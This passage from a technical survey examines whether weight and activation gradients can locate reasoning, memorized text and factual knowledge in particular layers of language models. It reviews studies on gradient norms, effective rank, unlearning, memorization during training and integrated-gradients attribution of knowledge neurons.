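The MAD falls by almost half from the shortest to the longest popular text. Irrelevant text raises it by 33% to 49% for popular articles and by 15% for unpopular ones. These effects are small compared with the 27-fold range on AQuA, which is probably why they are hard to see in the plots. Still, this model's gradients differ between real articles and irrelevant text, though less than between sound and shuffled reasoning.

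The comparison of reasoning with factual text is closest to fair at around 500 tokens. The MAD is 1.08 for medium-length Wikipedia text, 0.64 for detailed reasoning on AQuA and 0.67 on GSM8K. The distribution over depth is also similar, with an early-layer figure 3.1 times the last-layer figure for Wikipedia, 3.5 times for AQuA and 4.1 times for GSM8K. Most of the contrast between the two kinds of task therefore disappears when the texts have similar lengths, and there is little sign that the tasks depend on layers at different depths. However, the early-layer and last-layer figures each average over a third of the layers, so they could miss a peak that moves by two or three layers.

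### Length, difficulty and familiarity

Length affects these gradients because the loss is an average over tokens. Each token's gradient points in a somewhat different direction, so the gradients partly cancel when averaged. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, measured this effect on answers that models wrote during training. The average gradient norm was about 180 for answers of about 250 tokens and about 90 for answers of about 1,000 tokens. This is consistent with the norm shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. Multiplying each norm by $\sqrt{T}$ made the averages almost equal.

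Wen and colleagues needed this correction because they rewarded small gradient norms instead of correct answers. When they left it out, their model learned to write much longer answers and its accuracy collapsed. With the correction, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without their solutions raised its average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 69.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 67.1%. So a corrected gradient norm carries some information about the quality of an answer.

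If the AQuA figures followed the same rule, going from 3 tokens to 547 would shrink the MAD by a factor of $\sqrt{547/3} = 13.5$, leaving only a factor of 2 for everything else. But Wen and colleagues used the equivalent of the Frobenius norm, and the nuclear norm can shrink more slowly. If four tokens have gradients of norm 1 that share no directions, their average has four singular values of 1/4, so its Frobenius norm is 1/2 but its nuclear norm is still 1. In the Wikipedia data, the MAD fell 1.9-fold over an 8.2-fold increase in length, where the square-root rule predicts 2.9-fold. Extending that slower rate to AQuA gives a fall of about 5-fold. These rough calculations suggest that length alone accounts for a factor of between 5 and 13 out of the total of 27.

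Li and colleagues use the Wikipedia results to argue that the effect of detailed reasoning doesn't come from length. But most of the fall on AQuA happens between 3 and 60 tokens, and their shortest Wikipedia texts average about 100 tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover that range.

Length is only part of the explanation. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need unstated intermediate steps, and CREAK both have one-token answers, yet the MAD for bare answers is 12.07 on StrategyQA and 47.98 on CREAK. The difficulty of each token also matters. When the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 and a single competitor 0.05, the gradient at the vocabulary scores has magnitude 0.07. For the five equally likely letters it was 0.89, about 13 times as large. Detailed reasoning contains many tokens that are easy to predict. In the train problem, GPT-4o copies the lengths from the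 question, repeats each formula before using it, and gives the letter only after stating that the time is 4 minutes. Li and colleagues similarly explain the stability of slow thinking by saying that each step supplies the context for the next, which makes the tokens more predictable and the losses smaller.

Familiarity is a third influence. Unpopular articles had a MAD of 2.41, compared with 1.63 for popular articles of similar length. The increase was 68% in the early layers and 11% in the last ones. Bare answers to algebra questions also have their steepest value gradients in the early layers, so these layers may just respond most to anything the model predicts poorly, rather than store obscure facts.

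The instruction-tuned models show that an unfamiliar format can have the same effect. On AQuA's bare answers, the value-projection MAD was 17.32 for Qwen2-1.5B and 31.89 for its instruction-tuned version. On detailed reasoning, the two were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.59. Both models received the same questions and answers, but the tuned model received them in its chat format. A model trained to explain its answers probably assigns a low probability to a single-letter reply.

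Some of the experiments separate these influences. Shuffling the sentences keeps the length almost constant (547 tokens against 530 on AQuA) and uses the same sentences, so the larger gradients must come from the loss of coherence. The popularity comparison holds length roughly constant while familiarity changes. But none of the experiments holds the loss per token constant between reasoning and factual text. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning but none of the encyclopedia passages, so the effect of its style can't be separated from that of the reasoning. Its reasoning also didn't always reach the dataset's answer. In one ECQA example, the bare answer is "intelligence", but the detailed reasoning concludes "recall".

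Li and colleagues said they would release each example's loss along with the gradient statistics, which would let other researchers compare examples with equal losses without computing new gradients.

### Effective rank and the shape of the profile

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, extended the method to newer models with up to 14 billion parameters and added a measure of how many directions a gradient spreads over. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, $\tilde\sigma_j = \sigma_j / \sum_k \sigma_k$, and define the effective rank as

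$$\mathrm{erank}(G) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \tilde\sigma_j \ln \tilde\sigma_j\Big).$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the others are zero, the effective rank is $r$. The earlier matrix $A$, with singular values 4 and 3, has an effective rank of 1.98, and $B$, with 5 and 0, has an effective rank of 1. Multiplying a gradient by ten changes its nuclear norm but not its effective rank, so using both measures can distinguish a large gradient from one spread across several singular values.

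The follow-up compares instruction data (general requests with responses) with reasoning data. The instruction data came from three datasets, WizardLM, Magpie and OpenHermes 2.5, and GPT-4o rated the difficulty of the requests. The reasoning data came from GSM8K and s1.1, a harder set of mathematics problems, both with responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over the layers of Qwen2.5-7B for WizardLM, Magpie and both reasoning sets.

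| Data | Nuclear norm, value | Nuclear norm, output | Effective rank, value | Effective rank, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, easiest requests | 6.8 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| WizardLM, hardest requests | 3.1 | 3.3 | 114.9 | 167.8 |
| Magpie, easiest requests | 3.1 | 3.3 | 102.7 | 151.7 |
| Magpie, hardest requests | 3.0 | 3.3 | 118.0 | 195.1 |
| GSM8K | 2.4 | 2.8 | 126.7 | 263.1 |
| s1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 170.4 | 509.9 |

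Reasoning data produced smaller gradients that spread over more directions. Under three other methods of rating the WizardLM data, better-rated examples also had smaller nuclear norms and higher effective ranks. On Magpie, the nuclear norm hardly differed between easy and hard requests, but the effective rank did differ. The researchers conclude that effective rank is the better indicator of data quality and that more complex reasoning leads to richer updates.

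Length could also explain much of this. Each token adds a term of rank 1 to a weight gradient, so a text of 20 tokens can't produce a gradient of rank above 20. Harder requests tend to get longer responses, and DeepSeek-R1 writes long chains of thought before it answers. The follow-up doesn't compare texts of equal length, so part of the difference between 20.7 and 509.9 may come from the number of tokens. It also has no set of factual passages, so it compares reasoning with general instructions rather than with recall.

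Its result about the shape of the profiles is more useful for locating abilities. A given model's profiles had almost the same shape on every dataset, whether the data were good or bad, instructions or reasoning. The shape was also similar across sizes within a family. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B both have a peak in their middle layers on GSM8K. The profiles differed substantially between families. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, had higher nuclear norms in its early layers than Qwen2.5-3B. The 2024 study had found similar variety, with two peaks in Gemma 2 models, one in Qwen2 and no obvious peak in Llama 3.

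The middle peak in Qwen2.5 stays where it is when the text is an ordinary instruction. If it marked where the model reasons, it should weaken or move on such text, so it more likely comes from the model's architecture or pre-training, like the causes in the previous section. The position of the normalization can't be the only cause, because Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 both use Pre-LN.

The follow-up also measured whether gradients in adjacent layers point in the same direction. Their cosine similarities were within a few thousandths of zero for every kind of data tested. Unrelated matrices of this size nearly always have a cosine near zero, so this is weak evidence about how the layers' roles differ.

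### From gradient size to the location of reasoning

Showing that reasoning sits in particular layers would need a different comparison. The same model could write both the reasoning and the factual passages, which would remove differences of style. Researchers could then select passages with equal length and equal loss per token, and divide one gradient profile by the other at each layer. A peak in this ratio at a similar depth in several models would at least show that the difference depends on the task. The measurement would also have to include the MLPs, which both studies leave out.

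Separating the tokens within a response would also help. In the line "600/40 = 15", the model copies the 600 and the 40 from the question but has to compute the 15. Averaging the loss over the whole response gives all of these tokens the same weight, along with the headings and filler. A gradient taken only from the tokens the model has to work out would be closer to a measurement of reasoning. Similarly, in a Wikipedia article about a town, predicting its founding date depends on recalling a stored fact, but predicting most of the grammar around it doesn't.

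Even a clean difference in gradients wouldn't show what the layer does. Changing an early layer might improve an arithmetic answer because the layer passes clearer representations of the numbers to a later one that does the sum. To tell whether a layer does the reasoning or only prepares the inputs for it, researchers would have to disrupt the layer and check that this harms reasoning more than recall, and that equal disruption of other layers doesn't have the same effect.

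### Reinforcement learning

The gradients so far come from imitation: the model learns to reproduce a response that someone else wrote. Developers now also train reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program gives each one a reward $R_i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of an answer is

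$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)} ,$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the resulting gradient at the vocabulary scores. For each token, it is the difference between target and predicted probabilities, as in imitation, multiplied by a factor that depends on the advantage. Tokens that the model already predicts with confidence again contribute little. When all the answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no reward gradient in any layer.

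*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tracks gradients directly while a 4-billion-parameter model trains on GSM8K with GRPO. Their effective rank stays near 2. This isn't directly comparable to the hundreds in the 2025 follow-up, because the matrix and the formula for effective rank are both different. Here the matrix has one row for each answer in the group, so with groups of 2, 4 or 8 answers its rank can't exceed 8. A low value means that the answers to a problem pull the weights in only a couple of directions.

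Other researchers have measured how far the weights move over a whole training run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes under reinforcement learning fall in the intermediate layers, and that the size of these changes hardly depends on depth. "Intermediate" here seems to mean everything between the input embedding and the output head. The gradients may still have differed in size between layers, because Adam, the most common training algorithm, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its typical size. A layer with gradients ten times larger therefore doesn't move ten times as far.

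Which weights change also depends heavily on the starting model. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares five reinforcement-learning runs that began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. The runs changed many of the same weights, in visible stripes along particular rows and columns of the attention matrices. This resembles the finding that gradient profiles keep their shape across datasets.

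Even within a single matrix, the size of a weight change can be a poor guide to its effect on reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) breaks the weight changes from reinforcement learning into singular directions. The first direction produces most of the improvement in reasoning but doesn't account for most of the size of the change. A norm or an effective rank computed over the whole matrix would mostly measure the other directions.

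Two studies compare the layers where models change with the layers where interventions affect their answers. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used GRPO to train small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. Training reorganized the features in the middle layers, but activation patching located the choice of move in late layers. The study read activations only at the end of the prompt, so it would have missed any computation during the written reasoning.

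Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, measured how much training changed each layer's weights in models that take both images and text. The changes, measured by Frobenius norm, were largest in the middle third of the layers under both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But when they skipped one layer at a time in the original model, accuracy on text-only mathematics problems depended most on the last third. They then repeated the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Freezing either the middle or the late layers removed most of the gains, while freezing the early layers had a much weaker effect. The late layers were therefore about as necessary for the improvement as the middle ones, even though their weights changed less.

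## Weight gradients on text the model has memorized

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word. These passages are easier to study than encyclopedia articles because researchers can check exactly what the model has memorized. Several studies comparing gradients on memorized and ordinary text mostly point to layers near the input. Other methods point to late layers, and one test in which the correct layers were known shows that gradients can point to entirely wrong layers.

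### Reciting a passage and recalling a fact

Recalling a fact is different from reciting memorized text. A model that knows the capital of France can name it in a token or two, in answer to many differently worded questions. To recite a software licence, it must produce dozens of specific tokens in the right order, and an accurate paraphrase counts as a failure. A model might recite the licence and still be unable to answer a question about it.

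A model can recite a passage without storing every token, because grammar or context makes many of them easy to predict. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) describe earlier experiments in which a few tokens in a passage's opening triggered some of the later ones, and the model's general language ability filled in the rest. They argue that a whole paragraph, unlike a single fact, can't be reduced to one encoding at one point in the model.

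For these reasons, finding the layers involved in recitation doesn't show which layers supply facts, or vice versa. Research on facts has its own methods, such as attributing single facts to single neurons, and its results conflict. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, list studies that place factual knowledge in lower, middle or final layers. Their own experiments use a third kind of memory, wrong labels that a model has memorized, and they warn that it may not work like the other two.

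### Gradients on memorized paragraphs

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model with public training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs from that data and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. The memorized set was the 442 paragraphs for which the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The non-memorized set was the 12,422 paragraphs for which it got at most 10 tokens right before its first mistake. They left out the few hundred in between.

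They then computed the loss on the last 50 tokens of each paragraph and its gradient with respect to every weight matrix, treating each attention head separately. Each matrix's score was its largest absolute gradient entry, averaged over a batch of 50 paragraphs.

Gradients were larger overall for non-memorized paragraphs, as expected, since the model predicts them less well. Memorized paragraphs had more of their gradient in the lower layers, in both attention and MLPs, while non-memorized paragraphs had more in the higher layers. Partly memorized paragraphs were in between.

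Stoehr and colleagues write in their abstract that gradients in the lower layers are larger for memorized text than for non-memorized text, but in one figure caption they describe them as smaller. It is safer to claim only that the gradients for memorized text are more concentrated in the lower layers. For example, gradients of 3, 2 and 1 in the lower, middle and upper layers are more concentrated in the lower layers than gradients of 4, 6 and 8, even though they are smaller in every layer.

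The highest-scoring component was the value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). This head attends mostly to rare words, such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". The attention it gives a token correlates at −0.97 with how common the token is. Rare words also matter for recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token cut the number of correctly continued tokens by 45, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation began. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest.

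The evidence that this head performs the lookup is weaker. Its attention pattern shows which words it attends to, but not whether recitation depends on it, and activation patching pointed to other components. The score is also subject to the rescaling problem described earlier, because it depends on the relative scale of a head's value and output matrices.

### Unlearning through high-gradient weights

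Stoehr and colleagues tested their localization by trying to make the model forget. They trained it to minimize

$$C = -L(\text{memorized}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{non-memorized}),$$

where $L$ is the loss on a memorized paragraph and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on non-memorized paragraphs have moved from the original ones. The first term rewards forgetting and the second penalizes side effects. The researchers changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients of $C$, which is roughly 85,000 weights, and took ten steps with the Adam training algorithm.

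Training only the high-gradient weights caused more forgetting of the memorized paragraphs and less change to the others than training all the weights did. Training a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work. Replacing a memorized continuation with a specific alternative was harder than erasing it, but training only the high-gradient weights still worked about as well as training all of them.

The random comparison is less informative than it looks. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount $\eta$, so to first order it lowers $C$ by

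$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i| ,$$

where $S$ is the set of trainable weights and $g_i$ is the gradient of $C$ for weight $i$. Choosing the largest gradients makes this sum as large as possible for a given number of weights. If they average 20 times the size of randomly chosen ones, the first step is 20 times as effective, wherever the model stores the paragraph. A stricter test would train the random set until it caused the same amount of forgetting, then compare the side effects.

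Successful forgetting also doesn't show that an unlearning method found where the information was stored. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with models in which they had chosen the storage location. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on invented people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into groups, and training on each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the weights. They then applied several unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed.

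The score is the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen storage weight more than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose the modules it edits, scored 0.501 on birth cities in the smaller model. Yet after its edits, the model got every token of the targeted birth cities wrong and still correctly produced the other kind of personal data it was supposed to keep. A simple method given the storage weights scored 0.913 and erased the cities just as completely.

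The two methods differed more clearly on email addresses. The model still produced 36.8% of the tokens correctly after MemFlex, compared with 1.6% after the method with the right weights. Further fine-tuning on other personal data also brought back many of the addresses that MemFlex had suppressed, but far fewer of those that the method with the right weights had erased.

The test put MemFlex at one disadvantage because the storage weights were scattered about evenly across modules, so choosing modules well couldn't help. But MemFlex did no better when Boglioni and colleagues looked only inside the modules it had chosen. The even scattering also means that the experiment can't show which layers a model would otherwise use.

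Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, concluded from controlled experiments that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of weights. Stoehr and colleagues' result therefore shows that changing a small set of high-gradient weights is enough to disrupt recitation, but not that those weights store the paragraphs. The same doubt applies to choosing layers for editing facts.

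### How memorization builds up during training

In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied how training produces memorization, rather than only the finished model. They analysed models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, which has public training data and saved checkpoints. Most of their detailed results are for Pythia-1B.

Their method divides the change in a passage's loss during a training step among the sources of that step. Let $\Phi$ be the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the path from the old weights to the new ones, and let $u$ be the part of the step that comes from one source, such as another training text. That source changes the passage's loss by

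$$\mathcal{I} = -\Phi^\top u = -\sum_r \Phi_r^\top u_r ,$$

where $r$ runs over the layers. Suppose two layers have one weight each, with $\Phi = (4, 3)$ and $u = (0.02, -0.01)$. The training procedure subtracts $u$ from the weights, so the first layer lowers the loss by 0.08 and the second raises it by 0.03, for a net fall of 0.05. A gradient norm for each layer would show only the 4 and the 3, and would miss that the layers pull in opposite directions.

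The influence also equals $-\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi,u)$, where the cosine, or alignment, measures how far the update points in the direction that helps the passage. This separates three factors that can make a source influential: the passage's sensitivity to weight changes, the size of the update, and its direction.

Eichin and colleagues count a passage as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. They call a memorized passage "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" otherwise. They sampled 32 passages of each kind, along with two control groups of 32 that the model hadn't memorized, and filtered out code and passages with repeated parts.

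Memorized passages were more aligned with their own updates than the controls were. Through most of training, this self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. The two kinds of memorized passage differed more in how the rest of the training data affected them. From step 256 onwards, updates from other text worked against the recited passages but had a nearly neutral effect on the recollected ones. The researchers infer that training keeps overwriting recited passages and repeated copies restore them, whereas recollected passages occupy directions in the weights that other text mostly doesn't affect.

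Learning and overwriting were both strongest near the input. Sensitivity to weight changes and self-alignment were both highest in the lower layers for memorized passages. Other training data worked against recited passages mainly in layers 0 to 3, especially late in training. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, also worked against them in these layers. MLPs contributed more to self-alignment than any other component type, and about twice as much as they did for the control passages.

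The researchers then set the most influential weights to zero in the finished model. In Pythia-1B, zeroing as few as one in 50,000 of the weights outside the embeddings stopped the model from reciting any of the memorized passages and raised loss only modestly on the control passages. This is stronger evidence than a gradient profile alone, because it shows the selected weights matter for recitation.

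Most of those weights were in attention, although the MLPs had shown the greatest self-alignment. The MLPs' contribution may be spread over many weights, each with too small a share to be selected. So the component type with the largest total influence during training isn't necessarily the one where removing a few weights does the most damage.

In models with up to 1 billion parameters, removing a single attention head eliminated most of the memorization. Zeroing head 0 in layer 0 left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage extractable. It also raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, so the model's typical probability for the right token fell by about a fifth, a substantial side effect for a head supposedly specialized in memorization. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

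The gradient measures also carried some information that the loss didn't. At step 10,000, a simple classifier distinguished memorized passages from controls with 84.4% accuracy using the loss alone, 75.0% using the gradient measures alone and 90.6% using both. These figures come from only 128 passages. Eichin and colleagues also had to partly reconstruct the updates, because the saved checkpoints lack the optimizer's internal state. They simulated one step per checkpoint, left out momentum and estimated the scaling that Adam applies to each weight.

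### A control with a known answer

None of these comparisons shows how often gradients identify the right layers, because nobody knows in advance where an ordinary model stores a passage. Dankers and Titov built a case where they did know. They used four 12-layer models (BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m) and a set of text classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. The control worked as follows:

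1. They replaced 15% of a task's training labels with wrong ones. A model can't work out these labels from the text, so it has to memorize them.
2. They fine-tuned the model on this task but let it change only two layers: 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12.
3. At the same time, they trained the whole model on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Every layer therefore changed, but only the chosen two could learn the wrong labels.
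4. They scored all 12 layers with each localization method and checked whether the top-scoring layer was one of the two. Random guessing would succeed one time in six.

The gradient method computes the gradient that would make the model forget the wrong labels and adds up its absolute values in each layer. It does this as soon as the model has learned nearly all the labels, because the gradients become too small later in training. The method was compared with two more direct ones. Layer swapping replaces layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels. Layer retraining resets layers to their state before fine-tuning and trains them again on correctly labelled examples only. In both cases, a layer counts as important if changing it makes the model forget the wrong labels.

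Swapping and retraining almost always found a correct layer, though Dankers and Titov point out that the control favors methods that work layer by layer. Gradients found a correct layer just over 60% of the time, and on Pythia they barely beat random guessing.

The 60% figure includes two corrections, which the researchers chose using two tasks excluded from the final test. One subtracts the gradients for correctly labelled examples, and the other normalizes by the gradients of a model whose layers were frozen during fine-tuning. On those two tasks, the corrections raised the share of correct layers from 58% to 75% for BERT and GPT-Neo, but left it unchanged for OPT (58%) and Pythia (8%). Using the Frobenius norm instead of the sum of absolute values usually gave lower accuracy.

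When Dankers and Titov fine-tuned all the layers on 12 tasks, the results from gradients agreed fairly strongly with those from swapping and retraining layers. All three methods tended to give more weight to early layers, particularly on tasks that require understanding how sentences or words relate. No single layer held the labels, since for most combinations of model and task, changing any one layer caused less than 15% of the forgetting that changing all 12 layers did.

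This agreement is consistent with the failures in the control. In ordinary fine-tuning, importance changes gradually with depth, and a method can get the overall slope right even if it can't identify two specific layers. The methods might also share removal's bias towards early layers. Dankers and Titov take the agreement as support for their overall findings but advise against relying on gradients alone to locate memorization.

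Even the early-layer tendency may not hold in larger models. In a 24-layer OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the middle layers mattered most, though this model was tested only by swapping.

### Early layers or late attention

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) used a method that doesn't involve gradients and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about recitation. They made each token attend only to itself, one layer at a time, which stops attention from moving information between tokens but leaves the rest of the layer working. They tested GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters on passages the models had memorized.

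In the 24-layer GPT-Neo 1.3B, doing this in many of the last six layers greatly reduced recitation and hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. Doing it in the early layers also stopped recitation, but the model could no longer write coherent text. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in deeper layers is mainly responsible for memorization. The effect was weaker in larger models.

A model that can't write coherently can't recite either, so the early-layer result leaves open whether those layers play a part in memorization. The late-layer result may partly reflect how easily recitation fails. If an intervention makes the model choose a wrong token 2% of the time, it will complete a 50-token passage perfectly only 36% of the time, while its score on a multiple-choice test might hardly change. Menta and colleagues also counted individual matching tokens, but one wrong token can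 make all the later ones wrong too.

Dentan and colleagues propose that the two sides studied different kinds of memorized text. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages from the attention patterns of Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They tried 54 ways of dividing the passages into categories, on the assumption that a good division would be easy to learn from attention. The best one had three categories:

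- "Guess" passages are memorized, but the model can infer about half or more of the continuation from the opening, for example because it repeats a phrase.
- "Recall" passages are the other memorized ones.
- Non-memorized passages make up the rest.

Under this division, the lowest F1 score (a measure of accuracy) for any category was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% under an earlier four-way division. The researchers then traced which attention patterns the networks relied on. In Pythia 12B, the evidence for "guess" peaked at layer 6 and often consisted of links between repeated phrases. The evidence for "recall" peaked in the final layer and came mainly from attention to the few tokens just before the current one. Middle layers were more characteristic of non-memorized text, which could explain why Menta and colleagues could disable late attention with little harm.

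Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' samples were code, whose strict syntax makes continuations easier to guess. They suggest that the early-layer gradients and the layer 1 head mostly reflect such guessing, while Menta and colleagues' intervention disrupted recall.

This explanation looks incomplete, because Eichin and colleagues later removed code and repetitive passages and still found the strongest memorization effects in the lower layers. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Gradients during training show where learning a passage changes the model, while late attention may be needed to turn stored information into exact words. Dentan and colleagues' method also covers only attention, so it couldn't detect the role that Eichin and colleagues report for the MLPs. It identifies patterns that distinguish the categories, but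 the language model doesn't necessarily need those patterns.

The two studies also disagree about passages that appear only a few times in the training data. Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention pattern for them and argue that memorization from a few examples may be an illusion, because many such passages have near-copies elsewhere in the data or follow a template. Eichin and colleagues found that training overwrites these passages less than it overwrites frequently repeated ones. Both findings could be right if the finished model produces the two kinds of passage the same way but training preserves them differently. Dentan and colleagues suggest disabling late attention separately for "guess" and "recall" passages, which would test their explanation more directly.

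## Integrated gradients and the neurons credited with facts and reasoning

The studies of memorized text mostly added up weight gradients over an attention head or a whole layer, but activation gradients can be measured for a single neuron on a single prompt. A neuron here is one entry of the long vector in the middle of a layer's MLP, and its activation is the value of that entry at a given token. The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's column in the second MLP matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Since 2021, researchers have used gradients to credit particular neurons with particular facts, and more recently to find components that matter for reasoning. Every neuron belongs to a layer, so these lists of neurons also show which layers the method credits.

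### Saturation

The quickest estimate of a neuron's effect is its activation multiplied by its gradient. The estimate can be far too low when the model is already confident. Suppose a neuron's activation $a$ determines the probability of the right answer as follows:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2a-4)}} .$$

On some prompt, $a = 4$, so the probability is 0.982. The slope there is $2P(1-P) = 0.035$, so gradient times activation is 0.14. But setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability to 0.018, a fall of 0.96, which is almost seven times the estimate.

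Researchers call this saturation. The curve has flattened out by $a = 4$, so a small change in the activation hardly affects the answer, although a large one would destroy it. The slope is 0.21 at $a = 3$, 0.50 at $a = 2$, 0.21 again at $a = 1$ and 0.035 at $a = 0$. The gradient at $a = 4$ does not reflect the steep part of the curve around $a = 2$. This estimate is likely to be worst for the facts a model has learned best, because the model is most confident about them.

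### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method averages the gradient over all the values between a baseline $x'$ and the actual value $x$. For an output $F$ that depends on many values $x_i$, the score of the $i$-th is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

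In the example, the average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.241, and multiplying it by 4 gives 0.964, the true effect of setting the neuron to zero. This product always equals the true effect when only one value changes, because the integral of a function's slope is the change in the function.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\frac{a}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,a\right).$$

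With $m = 4$, the points are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the slopes add up to 0.955. With 20 points, the sum is 0.964, correct to three decimal places.

The score depends on the baseline, which represents the absence of a signal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a black image for image models and a zero embedding for text. For neurons, the usual baseline is an activation of zero. If the neuron in the example typically has an activation of 3, using 3 as the baseline reduces its score from 0.96 to 0.10, because the neuron is now compared with its usual activation instead of with zero. Both baselines are valid, but they can produce different rankings of neurons.

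When many values move together, their scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. This doesn't determine how the total is divided among the neurons. For example, two neurons might have activations $a = b = 4$, with the probability of the answer given by $1/(1+e^{-(2(a+b)-4)})$. Either neuron alone is enough for the answer. Moving one at a time gives each a score of 0.018, while moving both together gives each 0.49. A list of top neurons could leave both out in the first case and put both near the top in the second.

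The path from baseline to actual value also affects the scores. If the output is $g \times f$, and $g$ rises from 0 to 2 while $f$ rises from 0 to 3, the straight path gives each a score of 3. Raising $g$ first and then $f$ gives $f$ the whole 6, because $g$ has no effect while $f$ is zero. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), all such paths satisfy the same basic requirements as the straight one, except possibly symmetry. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only integrated gradients meets certain requirements, and they prove that it is the only method that meets certain stronger sets.

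Integrated gradients do avoid the rescaling problem of weight gradients, because an activation that becomes ten times larger has a gradient ten times smaller.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for the neurons involved in recalling individual facts in BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, whereas current chat models predict each word only from the words before it. They tested 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as capital cities and birthplaces, and phrased each relation in about nine ways. One prompt was "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank.

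A neuron's score was the integrated gradient of the right word's probability, with a baseline of zero and a 20-step sum. The selection then worked as follows:

1. For each prompt, they scored the neurons at the blank and kept those with more than 20% of the highest score.
2. For each fact, they kept only neurons that survived for a large enough share of its prompts. The prompts share the fact but not the wording, so this should remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.
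3. They started with a required share of 70% and adjusted it for each relation, five points at a time, until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Step 3 guarantees an average between two and five for any model, so this figure doesn't show that a model stores a fact in a few neurons, although it has often been cited as evidence for that. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, two facts with different relations shared 1.92.

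Most of the selected neurons were in BERT's topmost layers. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.35 or rise to about 0.66. When neurons were chosen by activation instead, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.47% and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%.

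The neurons also responded to the facts in ordinary text. On web passages that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 when the answer was masked. On passages selected only for mentioning the subject, with random words masked, the average was 0.019.

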